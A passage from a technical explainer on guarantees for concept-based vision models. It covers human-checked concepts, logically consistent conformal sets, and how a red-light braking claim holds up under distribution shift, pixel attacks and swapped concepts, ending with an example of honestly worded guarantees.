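| Skin cancer | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from people checking the concepts. Without their help, the safeguard never answered more images on the bird tasks than the network without concepts, and with $\tau = 10\%$ on flycatchers it answered 36.5% of images while that network answered 82.7%. A person can help the network without concepts only by classifying the image themselves, but someone who can't name a flycatcher can still check the colour of its wings. In a moving car there is no time to ask anyone, so the car has to slow down when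 the system declines to answer.

High accuracy on the images the model answers also doesn't guarantee that it detects red lights. Suppose 4% of frames contain a red light and $g$ gives "red light" a probability of 4% for every image, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If there are no other hazards, then with $\tau = 5\%$ the model never declines, is right on 96% of frames and drives through every red light. Conformal sets that are right on average over all frames have the same flaw. Developers can avoid it by calibrating on red-light images alone, just as the 0.1% limit comes from a test on red-light images.

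### Sets of concepts that agree with the rule

When a model gives a set of possible concepts and a set of possible answers, the two can contradict each other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, remove such contradictions in models with a fixed rule. Their method, COCOCO, does this in one pass by deleting every concept vector whose answer under the rule is not in the answer set, and every answer that no vector in the concept set produces. For example, if the answer set for a road scene is {brake} and the concept set is {(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0)}, COCOCO deletes (0, 0, 0) because its answer under the rule is not "brake".

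If the rule that derives answers from concepts always gives the true answer from the true concepts, the method loses the true answer or concepts only when one of the original sets missed them. If the original answer set misses with a probability of at most $\alpha$ and the concept set with at most $\beta$, each final set contains the truth with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$, or 80% when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10%. In one test, the attributes couldn't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks, so the rule could recover only 80% of the answers. The guarantee for the answers then falls to $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 62\%$, although the sets contained the right answer 89% of the time.

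On chest x-rays, the deletions reduced the average size of the concept set from 5.3 combinations to 2.9 and the share of sets that contained the true combination from 91% to 83%.

The most revealing results come from the digit additions in which models tend to confuse even and odd digits. The model trained without concept labels got 72% of the sums right, but only 13% of the digit pairs. Before the deletions, the concept set contained all 100 possible pairs, a clear sign that the predicted digits mean little. Afterwards, it contained about 12 pairs on average and included the true pair 90% of the time.

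The guarantee requires more labelled images as the list of concepts grows. The standard version divides $\beta$ among the concepts, so with 112 concepts and $\beta = 10\%$ each gets 0.09%. Each concept then needs at least 1,119 labelled images, or its set must include every value. A variant avoids the division and lets people choose the size of the sets. On the x-rays, sets of at most two answers and five concept combinations contained the truth 91% and 89% of the time, above the guaranteed averages of 82% and 77%. The method still has to list combinations of concepts, and Bortolotti and colleagues give the BDD-OIA driving data as an example where there may be too many.

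### Shift, attack and swapped names

The claims about red lights differ in what happens to them when conditions change, when someone attacks the image, or when $g$ has learned "red light" and "pedestrian" the wrong way round:

| Claim | New conditions | Attack on the pixels | Swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes when $g$ reports a red light | Holds | Holds | Holds, but for pedestrians |
| Brakes when there is a red light and $g$ reports it | Holds, perhaps for fewer lights | Holds, perhaps for fewer lights | Holds, but only where there is also a pedestrian |
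| Keeps braking near the listed photographs | Holds for the list only | Holds up to the certified size | Holds |
| Fails to brake at no more than 0.1% of red lights | Needs a new test | Needs certificates | The test would not have given 0.1% |

The 0.1% limit on the miss rate is the most fragile part of the claim. Suppose all 3,000 test images show daytime scenes, but 10% of the red lights that the car meets are at night. If $g$ misses every light at night, the overall miss rate is about 10%, a hundred times the stated limit. A random sample of 3,000 red lights from all journeys would include about 300 at night. If $g$ missed none of the 3,000, the 0.1% limit would hold overall, but the limit for night driving alone would be 1%.

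A miss rate on ordinary photographs doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed, because an attacker chooses images instead of drawing them at random. Developers can get a limit by combining the random sample with certificates. Suppose a verifier proves for 2,900 of 3,000 random red-light images that the model brakes on every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Then, with 95% confidence, an attacker limited to changes of size $\varepsilon$ can stop the model from braking at no more than about 4% of such lights. This claim is stronger than any in the table, but the driving experiment by Manginas and colleagues suggests that current verifiers may not be able to support it at a useful $\varepsilon$.

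A run-time filter is another defence. In one example from *GUARDIAN* (2026), small attacks on a taxiing aircraft's observations steer it off the runway. The filter keeps the aircraft on the runway by calculating a set of possible positions and adjusting the steering accordingly. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds between steps.

If the concepts are swapped, the model still brakes at every red light, but a test with correct concept labels would count nearly all of those lights as misses. The inequality would still hold, but its limit would be close to 100%.

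### Wording a guarantee

An honest guarantee separates the proof from the measurement and states where the measurement comes from:

In version 3 of the model, the decision layer provably outputs "brake" for every combination of predicted concepts that includes "red light". The concept predictor can miss red lights, but it missed none in a test on 3,000 images, each from a different daytime journey chosen at random in this city between March and June 2026. For red lights on journeys of this kind, the model therefore fails to output "brake" in at most 0.1% of images, with 95% confidence. This figure does not apply to night driving, snow, deliberately altered images or later versions of the concept predictor, and it does not cover failures of the brakes themselves.

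The version number matters because retraining $g$ can change its errors. Zheng and colleagues recommend updating these statements of assumptions whenever the model, its training data or its conditions of use change. They also point out that writing an assumption down does not guarantee that it holds.

The following sentence overstates the same evidence:

> The model is formally verified to stop at red lights.

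The proof concerns an output of $g$ named "red lights", but most readers would take the words to mean the lights in the street. The sentence also implies that the car stops, when the proof covers only the decision to brake, and it leaves out the miss rate and the test conditions. "The model always brakes when it detects a red light" would be true, but a reader can easily overlook how much the claim depends on detection. Developers who use that sentence should print the miss rate next to it.
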